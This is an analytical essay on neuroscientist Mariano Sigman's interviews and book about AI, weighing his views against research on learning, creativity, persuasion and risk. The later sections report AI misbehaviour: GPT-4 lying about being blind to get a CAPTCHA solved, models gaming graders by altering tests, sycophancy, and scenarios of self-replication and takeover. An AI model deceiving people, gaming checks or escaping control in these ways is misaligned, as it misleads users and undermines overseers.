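# Mariano Sigman's interviews and talks on artificial intelligence since 2023

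## Who Mariano Sigman is and where Sigman has spoken about AI

Mariano Sigman is an Argentine neuroscientist who writes popular books about the mind. In 2023 Sigman and Santiago Bilinkis, a technology entrepreneur, published *Artificial*, a Spanish-language introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers. Sigman has since discussed AI with a journalist in Madrid and with festival audiences in Colombia, including whether a chatbot can help someone think and whether machines might one day overtake people.

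Sigman trained first as a physicist at the University of Buenos Aires, then earned a doctorate in neuroscience at Rockefeller University in New York and did postdoctoral work in cognitive science at the Collège de France in Paris. He founded the Integrative Neuroscience Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires and, in 2014, a second neuroscience laboratory at Torcuato Di Tella University. The biography in *Mariano Sigman*, from the Argentine public university UNTREF, also lists several prizes, including a Career Development Award from the Human Frontier Science Program and a Scholar Award from the James S. McDonnell Foundation.

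It is less clear whether Sigman still runs either laboratory. The programme note in Hay Festival's *Mariano Sigman in conversation with the José Carlos Cueto* (2025) lists him as founder and director of the first. AI Speakers Agency's *Mariano Sigman*, an undated advertisement for him as a speaker, lists him as a former director of both and the current director of research and education at Scienseed, a science-communication company. The agency is probably right on this point, because it is promoting him and has little reason to call him a former director if he still holds either post.

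Before 2023 the public knew Sigman mainly for his work on language, decisions and mental health. HiCue Speakers' *Mariano Sigman*, another agency's profile, credits him with more than 150 scientific publications and two appearances at the TED conference in Vancouver, in 2016 and 2017. His earlier popular books include *The Secret Life of the Mind* and *El poder de las palabras* ("The Power of Words", 2022). His 2022 interview with Ethic, *Hemos convertido tratarnos mal en un hábito*, was about how the way people talk to themselves affects their mental health. AI was already part of his research, though. *Artificial and Human Intelligence in Mental Health*, an article by Sigman, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues in the journal *AI Magazine*, discusses computational psychiatry, which applies computer analysis to mental illness, and its ethics.

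Debate, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published *Artificial*, whose subtitle means "the new intelligence and the outline of the human". Miranda Baires (2025), in *Artificial. La nueva Inteligencia y el contorno de la humano*, a review for a Salvadoran journal, recommends the book as a readable introduction to the subject. It starts with Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, then covers Eliza, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum programmed in 1966, and the machines that beat the champions of chess and Go. Later chapters discuss conversation with chatbots, education (in a chapter called "educational earthquake"), work, psychology, weapons and the prospect of machines with superhuman powers. In its sales copy, Penguin Random House says that the book is not one of prophecies, and that Sigman and Bilinkis see a need for caution and responsibility but are "anything but pessimistic". The book is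 darker in places. Miranda Baires quotes a line in which Sigman and Bilinkis write that people are right to fear what may happen once something surpasses them.

### Generative AI, language models and AGI

Sigman's interviews and the book use a few technical terms. *Generative AI* is software that learns patterns from large collections of examples and then produces text, images, sound or video. A *large language model* is a generative AI system trained to predict text, such as the models behind ChatGPT.

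Training works roughly as follows. A neural network, a program built from many simple units with adjustable connections, receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The lower the probability it gave the word that actually came next, the larger the penalty, and the training procedure adjusts the connections to reduce that penalty. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers usually then train the model further, using people's judgements of its answers to make them more useful.

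In a passage that Miranda Baires quotes, Sigman and Bilinkis say, "Once we tell it the what, the AI finds the how." Nobody writes down rules of grammar or facts about the world for the machine to follow. They give the example of AlphaZero, whose makers specified what counted as winning at chess and Go. The program learned strategy by playing against itself.

The 2023 book names two resulting weaknesses of language models. A system trained to produce likely text can state falsehoods with confidence, which specialists call *hallucination*, and its knowledge ends at the date its training stopped. The second weakness is now somewhat less limiting because some chatbots can search the web.

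*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that could do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. The term refers to a level of ability and doesn't imply consciousness or a particular design. The journalist Antonio Martínez Ron (2023) asked Sigman what an AGI was and whether it was a kind of new god. Sigman rejected the comparison to a god but didn't define AGI, so the definition given here is the common one.

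All of this was new to most of the public when the book appeared. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 and had 100 million users two months later, according to *The algorithmic mirror* (2026), an article on what the social sciences can contribute to studying how people interact with AI. Sigman spoke with Martínez Ron less than a year after the launch.

### The documented appearances

Publishers or hosts have documented four of Sigman's conversations about AI since the book came out. One is the Martínez Ron interview for the Spanish news site elDiario.es. The other three took place under the Hay Festival name, a literary festival that began in Wales and also runs editions in Colombia. The festival has put online a page on the conversation with José Carlos Cueto, as well as *Mariano Sigman in conversation with Claudia Aponte* (2025) and the undated *Mariano Sigman en conversación con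 Rita Sierra*.

| Date | Place | Interviewer | Occasion | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published 19 October 2023 | Madrid | Martínez Ron | Press interview; the book had just come out | Full text, in Portuguese translation |
| 2025, no day given | Cartagena, Colombia | José Carlos Cueto | Hay Festival | Programme note, plus audio for subscribers |
| 2025, no day given | Medellín, Colombia | Claudia Aponte | Hay Festival, under the title "The new intelligence" | Programme note |
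| No date; probably 2025 | Universidad de Cartagena, Claustro de San Agustín | Rita Sierra | Hay Festival, event HFJ9 | Programme note |

The date of the Sierra conversation is an inference. Its programme note is identical to the one for Cueto's session except for the interviewer's name. Both notes give the year in brackets after the book's title, which the Medellín note doesn't, and both sessions were in Cartagena. The festival most likely wrote one text for Sigman's 2025 visit to the city and used it twice. But it could also have reused an older text, and a 2024 event would fit the description of *Artificial* as a "new book" at least as well.

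The Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, a Catholic university institute in Brazil, reposted the elDiario.es interview within days, on 24 October 2023, in a Portuguese translation by the organisation Cepat. This is the version that gives the conversation in full, with an introduction by Martínez Ron followed by seventeen questions and remarks and Sigman's replies. They cover the threat from AI, chess, deception, art, schoolwork, whether Sigman would recreate a dead relative's voice, and whether a machine could have written the book.

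The Cueto session matters most for 2025 because Hay Festival has an audio recording of it, available to subscribers of Anytime, its online archive. The three programme notes all give the same short biography and the same statement that Sigman discusses the benefits and challenges of AI and how it can transform reality. Organisers can write such notes months before a talk, so they are evidence of what the organisers expected Sigman to discuss, not of what Sigman said on stage.

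The list is almost certainly far from complete. Authors with a new book from a large publisher commonly give many interviews in a few weeks, and the gap of more than a year between Madrid and the Colombian festivals seems more likely to come from missing records than from Sigman not speaking about AI. The two agencies' profiles show that Sigman also gives paid talks, and talks to companies often leave no public record. None of the four conversations is dated 2026, so they are no guide to whether Sigman spoke about AI that year or what he thought.

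### How far to trust the record

All four occasions were tied to Sigman's book *Artificial*. It had just been printed when Martínez Ron introduced Sigman, and the festival was still presenting it as new in 2025. Promotion affects which topics come up more than what Sigman says about them. Alarm also sells books about AI, so an author looking only for sales could have chosen it. But a conversation arranged around a book tends to stay with the book's themes, and its author has little occasion to say which chapters have aged badly.

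The interviewer's choices probably matter more. About half of Martínez Ron's seventeen prompts start from a fear: that AI is a threat, that people have already submitted to it, that it will take the creative jobs and leave the drudgery to humans. One is about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warnings that AI could endanger democracy. Someone answering a run of such questions will often sound soothing, because the natural reply to an alarmed question is to qualify it. The same person might sound more worried with an enthusiastic interviewer.

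None of Martínez Ron's seventeen questions concerns laws, the conduct of AI companies, or the pause letter, in which the Future of Life Institute had asked laboratories seven months earlier to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Sigman does not raise these subjects either, but he had a limited number of answers and used them to address what the journalist asked, so his silence does not show that he opposes regulation or is indifferent to it.

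Even some of Sigman's vocabulary comes from the interviewer, Martínez Ron. He asks whether a chatbot is a sparring partner, someone to test ideas against, and Sigman replies "Exactly" and builds on the idea. The view is fairly Sigman's, since he accepts and explains it, but the exchange isn't evidence that he thinks in those terms unprompted.

Printed interviews are also edited, and this one may show signs of it. After the sparring answer, Sigman moves without a prompt to a story about showing the technology to his mother. He may have kept talking, or an editor may have removed a question between the two. Most of his replies are only a few sentences long, which is short for an author explaining a book aloud, and editors may have cut qualifications to save space.

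Translation can also shift the tone, since an English quotation from this interview has passed from Spanish to Portuguese to English. For example, Sigman compares AI to *a mata*, a dangerous but fascinating place full of life. The Portuguese word covers woodland and wild forest, so the original Spanish may have been *selva* (jungle) or the much less menacing *bosque* (forest). The translated quotations are reliable enough for the gist of his answers, but not for arguments that depend on a single word.

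It is also not always clear whose opinion one is reading. Martínez Ron often addresses both authors in the plural ("do you agree?"), but only Sigman answers. His statements in the first person singular are his own views, though he may be speaking for both authors when he explains what the book is for. Passages from *Artificial* belong to both authors, and Miranda Baires's quotations don't indicate who drafted which line. These passages are useful evidence of what Sigman was willing to sign in 2023, but answers in his own voice are better evidence of what he emphasizes.

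Sigman's agreement with Bilinkis in 2023 is not evidence that he agrees with what Bilinkis has said since. Hadad (2026) interviewed Bilinkis for the podcast of the Argentine news site Infobae in *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros, es ridículo*, published on 27 November 2026. Bilinkis, an economist who co-founded the office-supplies company Officenet in 1997, warned of disinformation, cyberattacks and social manipulation and called for limits and regulation. The headline quotes him as finding it ridiculous to think that humans would set the rules for a creature more intelligent than themselves. The interview may update what Bilinkis, though not Sigman, said in their book.

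## What Sigman says AI is and how people should use it

In the 2023 interview with Martínez Ron, Sigman describes a chatbot as something to argue with. He thinks people are wrong to treat it as an authority or a rival. Much of what he says about chess and art supports the point about rivalry. His comparison with Socrates supports the point about authority, and his practical advice also comes from that comparison.

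### A partner to think with

Martínez Ron asked whether undetectable AI in art and schoolwork was leading to a world of impostors. Sigman said that people had been mixing reality and fiction since the *Iliad*, then suggested using chatbots for conversation in the manner of Socrates. "When you want to think about something, you need an interlocutor," he said. Martínez Ron objected that chatbots sometimes produce nonsense. Sigman replied that "GPT is not a provider of truths" and that users need to know what it can and cannot offer. He said that someone who uses it to test ideas may find the right questions or an idea worth adopting.

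The argument seems to go like this:

1. Thinking something through goes better with someone who answers back.
2. A chatbot can answer back.
3. For this purpose an answer can be useful even when it is false, because it only has to provoke a better question or an idea worth checking.
4. So a chatbot that sometimes talks nonsense is still worth talking to, provided the user knows that it does.

Sigman never states the third step, but the argument depends on it, and it is mostly right. An objection to a plan is good or bad regardless of who makes it, and the person with the plan can often judge it by thinking. A statistic is different because it is useful only if it is true.

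In an example that is not Sigman's, a teacher wants her school to start lessons an hour later. She could use a chatbot as an oracle by asking it whether later starts improve grades. It replies that they do, with a percentage and the name of a study, and she copies both into her proposal. If the model has hallucinated the study, her proposal now contains a falsehood. Even if the study is real, she is no better at defending her plan than before.

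Or she could first write down her own case, that teenagers are short of sleep, and then ask the chatbot what a parent who opposed the change would say. It suggests that parents who start work at eight would have nobody to take the younger children to school, and that teenagers might simply go to bed an hour later. She can judge the first objection from what she knows of the families. The second is a factual question she hadn't thought to ask, and she has to look up the answer elsewhere. Even if both objections are wrong, she will have a better proposal.

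The condition in step 4 is harder to meet than it sounds. Anyone can learn that chatbots make things up and still not know which sentences are invented, and the people who most want help with a subject are usually the least able to tell.

The comparison with Socrates is also a little off. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates mostly asks the questions and picks apart other people's answers. With a chatbot, the user normally asks the questions. The analogy works only if the user challenges the chatbot's answers as Socrates would, or tells the chatbot to ask the questions. People also tend to like agreement, so chatbots trained on their ratings often endorse whatever the user already thinks, which specialists call sycophancy. This makes them less useful as sparring partners. The teacher got round this by asking for the opposing case, but she had to know to do that.

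### What experiments on learning have found

If Sigman is right, people who argue with a chatbot should think better afterward than people who just accept its answers, and ideally better than people who work alone.

The best-known study in this area, the preprint *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), doesn't test that directly. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had 54 people write short essays over three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, another a search engine, and the third had no help. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a statistical measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are related, and the unaided group the strongest. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two of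 18 in each of the other groups.

*Apagón mental* ("mental blackout"), a 2025 report in the Chilean newspaper LUN, has a headline that goes well beyond the evidence. People who hand part of a task to a machine will probably do less mental work on it, but a recording of less work does not show damage. In a story from the news agency AFP, republished by Jalisco TV, the researcher behind the study said it was too early to draw conclusions from such a small sample. Ashley Juavinett, a neuroscientist at the University of California San Diego who took no part in the study, said the paper lacked the evidence and methodological rigour to support conclusions about what language models do to the brain.

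The bigger limitation for Sigman's argument is that Kosmyna's team never compared active with passive use. They gave one group ChatGPT and let its members use it as they liked. The closest they came to a comparison was a fourth session, in which 18 people returned and swapped conditions. Those who had written unaided and then got ChatGPT remembered their essays better than those who had started with ChatGPT and then wrote unaided. This fits the teacher's second method, in which she makes her own case first, but with so few people it is weak evidence.

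A much larger experiment did vary how the chatbot behaved. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. One group had an ordinary chatbot, another had a chatbot instructed to give hints and withhold the answer, and a third had only their usual materials. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint-giving one by 127%. On a later exam without chatbots, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had used only their usual materials, while the hint group did about as well as them.

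A chatbot that made students do the next step themselves prevented the harm. But those students didn't end up better at mathematics than students who used textbooks and notes, although Sigman's argument seems to imply some gain. The students with the ordinary chatbot also didn't think they had learned less, which is a problem for advice that relies on users knowing what the tool is doing for them.

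Imminent, the research centre of the translation company Translated, describes another 2025 experiment, by Yin and colleagues, in which a chatbot encouraged people to notice their uncertainty, check their reasoning and reflect on their errors. This changed both learning outcomes and measures of how people processed the task.

The most relevant evidence from 2026 is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, in which Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Within the AI group, those who had the assistant write or fix the code for them typically scored below 40%. Those who asked it about concepts, or asked it to explain the code it had produced, scored 65% or more, about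 the same as the group without AI.

This study does separate active from passive use, and the gap is large. But the developers chose how they worked, and the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway. Only a handful of people followed each pattern of use. The research came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to want this result.

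In both the Turkish and the programming study, people who used AI in the better way did about as well as those who worked alone, and people who used it in the worse way did much worse. These results support Sigman's distinction between the two ways of using a chatbot, but there is much less evidence for his suggestion that the better way improves a person's thinking. However, the students and developers were learning something new, and the tests measured what they retained. An expert looking for a flaw in an argument has a different aim, and Sigman, a career researcher, may have had that sort of use in mind.

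### Deep Blue and the idea of a rival

Martínez Ron asked Sigman whether he had ever caught himself celebrating an AI's mistake as a win for humans. Sigman said no, but called himself an exception. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he said, many people took it as a defeat for humanity. Sigman saw it as "a victory of humanity against humanity", in which the human ability to think abstractly, write programs and build computers beat the ability to reason with the brain alone.

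This is hard to dispute as a description of Deep Blue, because engineers designed its chips and strong chess players helped tune how it evaluated positions. It fits AlphaZero, the book's own example, less well, because that program found its strategy without human help. People still built it, so Sigman could call its wins human ones. But by that reasoning nothing a machine did could ever count as a defeat, so the argument is no help in judging whether a particular machine is good news. It is also more about who deserves credit than about how people are affected. A translator who loses work to a language model may agree that the model is a human achievement and be no better off.

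When Martínez Ron asked whether the danger was that machines would take instructions too literally, Sigman answered that new neural networks don't really function like programs. He said they contain rules that coexist, much as a brain does, and gave the example of a hungry person who wants to eat but also knows not to steal someone else's food. Taken literally, the claim about programs is wrong, since a neural network runs as a program on a computer. Sigman presumably means that many learned tendencies combine to produce each answer, which is true. That doesn't settle whether the resemblance to a brain goes any deeper, and Martínez Ron did not go on to ask about machine consciousness.

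Sigman calls AI a tool, but also compares it to a brain and to a conversation partner. In the same interview he says that it makes its own decisions within the limits of its programming, which ordinary tools don't do. These descriptions are compatible if "tool" is advice about the attitude users should take and the rest describes how the machine works, which seems the fairest reading.

### Creativity and the unsigned cathedral

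Sigman also favors collaboration when he talks about art. Asked whether AI would force people to rethink creativity, he said that all human creativity stands on the shoulders of giants. He cited *F for Fake*, Orson Welles's film about forgery, in which Welles reflects on Chartres cathedral, an unsigned masterpiece. "Who built Chartres Cathedral?" Sigman asked, adding that laying the last stone hardly makes someone the author.

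This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a work must have a single creator who drew on no one else's work, since plenty of human art fails that test. But it doesn't address other complaints about AI art. Unlike the masons at Chartres, who knew what they were building, many living writers and illustrators found out only afterwards that companies had trained models on their work. Someone could accept Sigman's view of shared authorship and still think that those companies should have asked permission.

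He also passed quickly over employment. When Martínez Ron suggested that machines would end up with the creative jobs and humans with the hard labour, Sigman acknowledged that a negative reaction was inevitable but urged people to be more curious and to think of AI as a tool or a muse, not an adversary. That may be sensible advice for an artist deciding how to use AI, but it doesn't address the question, because whether the artist has paid work depends largely on what clients and employers do. Penguin Random House's sales copy for *Artificial* raises the possibility that things made by people will become more valuable, but only as a question.

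A muse probably has to offer things the artist wouldn't have thought of, and there is some evidence that language models can do this. The psychologist Jay Olson devised a test of divergent thinking that rewards people for producing words with little connection to one another. BrainFacts' *Can AI Truly Match Human Creativity?* explains that someone who responds to "cooking" with "phosphorus" scores higher than someone who responds with "oven". In a 2024 preprint, Olson and colleagues compared AI models with 100,000 human responses, and some of the models scored above the human average. Those models are now two generations or more out of date, and listing unrelated words is very different from making a painting. But a muse only has to supply raw suggestions for the artist to develop, which is also how Sigman wants people to use a chatbot's ideas.

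He put this most hopefully in a reply about the dreamlike look of AI images. Martínez Ron asked whether people were building a mind that could dream for them. Sigman said that it could also give form to people's own dreams, and that the key idea was using AI to reach places that were previously unreachable. His later talks seem to cover similar themes. An undated profile by the speakers' agency Thinking Heads, which mentions a more recent book on friendship, advertises a talk by Sigman on how AI "challenges and expands our cognitive and social boundaries". This is weak evidence of what he tells audiences because the wording is the agency's.

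### Machines that make mistakes

Martínez Ron brought up hallucinations and asked whether people were creating an intelligence with their own defects. Sigman instead explained why people might warm to such a machine. He said that perfection impresses people but they connect with vulnerability, which is why the heroes of Hollywood films slip and stumble.

This is hard to apply to hallucination because the audience can see the hero stumble. A language model produces false dates in the same assured prose as true ones, so a reader who doesn't already know the date won't notice the error. Errors can evoke empathy only if people catch them. Empathy may even work against Sigman's advice, since someone who grows fond of a chatbot for its harmless blunders could become less suspicious of it. Imminent describes a related ambiguity, in which chatbots' words sound as though an agent were behind them,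 even to people who know that no human mind is.

Sigman found it ironic that people call AI cold yet have such strong feelings about it. He told Martínez Ron that when he showed the technology to his mother, her reaction reminded him of the day she first took him to see the sea. He also thought part of the public's confusion came from ignorance, because people hadn't used AI. By late 2026 far more people have used chatbots, and many of them are still worried, so unfamiliarity can't have been the whole explanation.

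Sigman's own feelings were clearest when Martínez Ron asked whether he would use AI to bring back a dead relative. He said he had adored his grandfather, who died when Sigman was in his twenties, and that he would recreate his grandfather's voice and the stories he used to tell. He wouldn't want to see an image of his grandfather, because he wouldn't find it believable.

That reason is about quality, so a good enough video might remove it. Some people would object to the voice as well, because the dead man never agreed to it or because it could get in the way of grieving, but Sigman mentions neither concern. The stories raise a more ordinary problem, since a model would have to hallucinate any that nobody had recorded or written down. Sigman heard the originals and would probably notice a false one, which most people can't do when they ask a chatbot about history or medicine.

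### A book in the author's own style

Sigman and Bilinkis say in *Artificial* that they did not use ChatGPT to write it. Martínez Ron ended the interview by asking whether an AI could have written such a book. "No, not yet," Sigman said. He thought it might be a matter of time, but didn't know whether that meant two years, five or ten. He saw nothing to stop a person from one day giving an AI all the information and getting back a book with their own ideas and style. He thought people might even order the film they wanted to see.

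The two-year mark passed in October 2025, and the five-year mark falls in October 2028. That range is so wide that it is hardly a prediction. The firmer claim is that nothing stands in the way in principle, and events since October 2023 have supported it.

Length is no longer an obstacle, since a language model in 2026 can plan a book from an author's notes, draft it chapter by chapter and revise the whole. Style was harder, and the best evidence on it came almost exactly two years after the interview. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the models worked only from a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. After the researchers trained a model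 further on each author's complete works, expert readers preferred the AI's passages for both stylistic fidelity and writing quality.

Sounding like Sigman for a 450-word passage is easier than keeping an argument interesting for the eleven or twelve chapters of *Artificial*, which has more than 200 pages. A fair test would be to train a current model on Sigman's earlier books, give it the notes for *Artificial* and let readers compare the two versions without knowing which was which. The model would very likely produce a complete and readable book. It is harder to guess whether readers would like it as much, but "not yet" is no longer a safe answer to Martínez Ron's question.

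The book Sigman imagines would still contain the author's ideas, since the author supplies them at the start. But many writers find out what they think by writing, and ordering a finished book skips that step, which makes it much more like consulting an oracle than sparring.

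## What Sigman says about danger, regulation and a pause

Martínez Ron opened the 2023 interview by reminding Sigman that, according to *Artificial*, humanity's days as the most intelligent species on the planet seem to be numbered. He then asked how much of a threat generative AI was, and later asked about deception and democracy.

### Pencils, bombs and species

Sigman said that AI differs from other technologies because it has some autonomy. A pencil doesn't decide to write and a bomb doesn't decide to go off, but an AI makes its own decisions within the limits of its programming. He said this gives it a "sense of agency", agency being the capacity to choose actions in pursuit of a goal. He added that many of its decisions involve observing itself, which begins to resemble the human intellect.

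The contrast is real, but it is one of degree. A landmine explodes without anyone choosing the moment, and a homing missile corrects its own course. AI systems differ because they can find more ways to do a job. A missile can only steer towards its target. If a company asks an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to cut travel costs, the agent might bargain with hotels, rewrite the expenses policy or cancel the sales team's flights without anyone having listed those options in advance.

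A lot depends on what Sigman means by the frame. In an ordinary program it is a set of instructions, but in a neural network it is mostly the goal that training rewarded, plus whatever files and accounts the operator lets the system use. In a passage that Miranda Baires quotes from the book, Sigman and Bilinkis reject the idea that machines can't outdo people because people designed them. Pupils can surpass their teachers, they write, and neural networks can learn things nobody taught them. Someone who sets the goal may therefore have little idea what methods the system will find, which makes the frame less reassuring.

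Sigman then told Martínez Ron that if an AI could make copies of itself with differences that made them fitter, it would also begin to look like a species, "a collective that can make its own decisions". He didn't claim that any AI was doing this in 2023. His condition is close to the textbook definition of natural selection, in which offspring resemble their parents, differ slightly from one another, and survive or reproduce at different rates because of those differences.

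Software is easy to copy, but identical copies don't evolve. Variation arises when a laboratory trains a new model, and AI now does part of that work, including writing code and training data. People still choose which models to keep and release, so the process is more like breeding dogs than evolution in the wild. Breeders tend to get the traits they select for, and AI companies select heavily for models that customers like and that score well on tests. Sigman's comparison would fit much better if AI systems could spread to new computers without permission. The fittest systems would then be those best at spreading and hardest to remove, even if nobody intended that.

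His last step, from a species to a collective that makes decisions, doesn't follow, because oaks are a species and don't make decisions. Acting together is the more worrying half of the comparison, and AI systems could do it without evolving, since copies of one model share the same training and can exchange messages.

In the eleventh chapter of *Artificial*, Sigman and Bilinkis describe a more familiar concern, that an intelligence could become able to redesign its own neural network, improve its training methods and rewrite its code. They consider this a critical point, and a single system could reach it without a population of competing systems.

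### Numbered days

Martínez Ron asked whether losing first place would be good or bad, and Sigman didn't say. "We know that this will happen," he answered, but he added that our days being numbered doesn't mean there are few of them left.

The word "know" is too strong. Pupils can surpass their teachers, which shows that machines could overtake people, and their record in chess and Go makes this more plausible. It would be certain only if people also kept building more capable systems and no war, law or technical obstacle stopped them for good. The point about timing is correct, but Sigman gave no date, so what he said would fit both five years and fifty.

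Specialists in 2026 still disagree widely about dates. In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. The researcher Ege Erdil was less alarmed in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself rapidly enough before 2029 to become better than any human expert, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040.

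These forecasts are about different events. A takeover means AI seizes control from people, which it might do without beating every expert, or never attempt even if it could. Full automation means machines can do all the work. Christiano also didn't say what probability he meant by "high". If Erdil's median is right, full automation will come 17 years after Sigman's interview, and Sigman was right not to call it imminent. If Christiano's fear comes true, a takeover will come within about six years of the interview, and even that might not have sounded imminent in 2023.

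Sigman's distinction is a fair answer to panic, but it doesn't justify waiting, because people need to know whether they have enough time to prepare. By Erdil's figures, AI probably won't surpass every expert before 2029, but there is a one-in-five chance that it will. Homeowners insure against fires that are far less likely, and that much chance of such a large change in just over two years is a good reason to start preparing now.

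The book is blunter about what comes afterward. In the passage on fear that Miranda Baires quotes, Sigman and Bilinkis say that whatever surpasses humans might decide whether humans go free, on a leash or in cages. In the eleventh chapter they write that the most intelligent species sets the rules, that machines will surely be that species at some point, and that "they, and not we" will then set them. Yet Sigman told Martínez Ron that people shouldn't fear, respect or admire AI so much. He may have been thinking of the chatbots of 2023 in the interview and of their distant successors in the book, which would make the statements consistent, but he doesn't make that distinction himself.

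### Children who lie

Martínez Ron brought up an AI that had got past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, by convincing a person that it was blind. At that point, he said, empathy turns to terror. He was evidently referring to a test described in OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve the puzzle. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said no and claimed to have a vision impairment.

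Sigman replied that AI, like children, learns to deceive very well and has to break certain rules before it discovers the consequences. He added that learning, for both, involves much more than applying rules literally, because it always requires understanding exceptions and nuances.

Sigman's comparison between children and language models is good in one way, since both can become able to deceive before they have any reason not to. But it is not obvious what a model loses by lying. A child who lies may lose the trust of people she loves and has to go on living with, whereas a model in training gets a lower score, and only if the people or programs grading it notice the lie. That penalty could teach the model to be honest, or to lie only when nobody can check. Many children learn the latter too, so the comparison is less reassuring than Sigman suggests.

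Parents are better than small children at spotting lies, but Sigman expects machines to become more intelligent than the people who train them, which would make this kind of supervision harder. In the eleventh chapter of *Artificial*, he and Bilinkis use the same image to make nearly the opposite point. In the interview, growing up means learning restraint, but in the book they write that machines may follow human directions in their "childhood" and will later set the rules themselves.

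Sigman's remark about literal rules has held up better. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments on older versions of the company's model, Claude. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Teaching the reasons carried over to quite different situations, while training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but not on separate audits.

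But the method isn't dependable yet. Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that this training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May experiments show that good behaviour can spread beyond the training examples, but Lindsey's remark suggests that it often doesn't. Sigman's analogy rests on the assumption that a lesson about lying will carry over to new situations. That is roughly true of children, but developers have to check whether it is true of a model.

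Sigman thought neural networks needn't take instructions too literally because they hold several rules at once, like a hungry person who knows not to steal. He was largely right. If someone asks a current chatbot for the fastest way to empty a flat, it won't suggest setting the flat on fire, because it has learned from a vast amount of text what people usually mean, including much that they leave unsaid.

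But holding several rules at once doesn't determine which one wins, and some hungry people do steal. The CAPTCHA lie wasn't a case of literal-mindedness either, since the model's answer was well suited to the worker's suspicion. Christiano also worries about failures that don't come from taking instructions too literally. He thinks training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. For example, an AI asked to fix a program so that it passes its tests might alter the tests instead, though it may have correctly interpreted what the programmer wanted. A better grasp of nuance wouldn't prevent that, and could make the cheating harder to spot.

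Sigman seems less confident in the book than in the interview. Miranda Baires notes that Sigman and Bilinkis cite Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, and says nobody can guarantee that an AGI would obey them.

### Harari's warning and the power to persuade

Harari based his warning about democracy on the idea that AI had hacked language, humanity's "operating system". Laws, money and religions depend on stories that people tell one another, so in Harari's view a machine that can tell convincing stories gains influence over all of them. When Martínez Ron asked Sigman whether he agreed, Sigman said that it could happen, but that history was already full of hackings and tragedies. "We don't need AI to destroy our principles and values," he said, because people can do that by themselves.

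This is true, but it shows only that AI isn't necessary for the harm. AI could still make the harm more likely or much worse, just as the machine gun made it easier for armies to slaughter one another, though they had done so long before it.

The obvious change AI brings to persuasion is scale. A campaign with 200 canvassers who each have 20 conversations a day would need 250 days to speak to a million people. A chatbot could hold all of those conversations in a day, so it would add substantially to the campaign even if it were only as convincing as an average canvasser.

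It may be much more convincing than that. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence, because people can tell a researcher that they have changed their minds without giving up any money.

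Covert persuasion by chatbots looks weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla describe an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot.

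The result is evidence against the idea that a friendly assistant will reshape its users' politics without their noticing, but it concerns only one policy, and people who seldom raised that policy would have heard few arguments about it. The 21-point effect is large, but it comes from study participants. Outside a study, many people would close the window when a chatbot started lecturing them about economic policy. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if someone had come to love the chatbot, the kind of relationship that most worried Harari.

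The best defence of Sigman is that he never said AI adds nothing. He first granted Harari's point, and went on to say that AI used against humans is a very powerful tool with a great capacity for manipulation. His remark about history is best read as a warning against blaming AI for everything. If voters already distrust courts and newspapers, removing chatbots won't restore their trust. Democracies also survived radio and television, which gave propagandists huge audiences. Sigman could add that defenders of democracy can use AI too, although that helps less if their opponents have more money or fewer scruples.

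Read that way, Sigman's answer is reasonable, but it conflicts with what he had said a few minutes earlier. "Used against humans" implies that a person is using the AI, whereas he had just distinguished AI from a bomb by saying that AI makes its own decisions. A companion chatbot might learn in training that flattery and guilt keep people talking, even if nobody asked it to manipulate them. His reply about Harari leaves out this possibility, although it is consistent with his own description of AI as autonomous.

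### The pause letter and regulation

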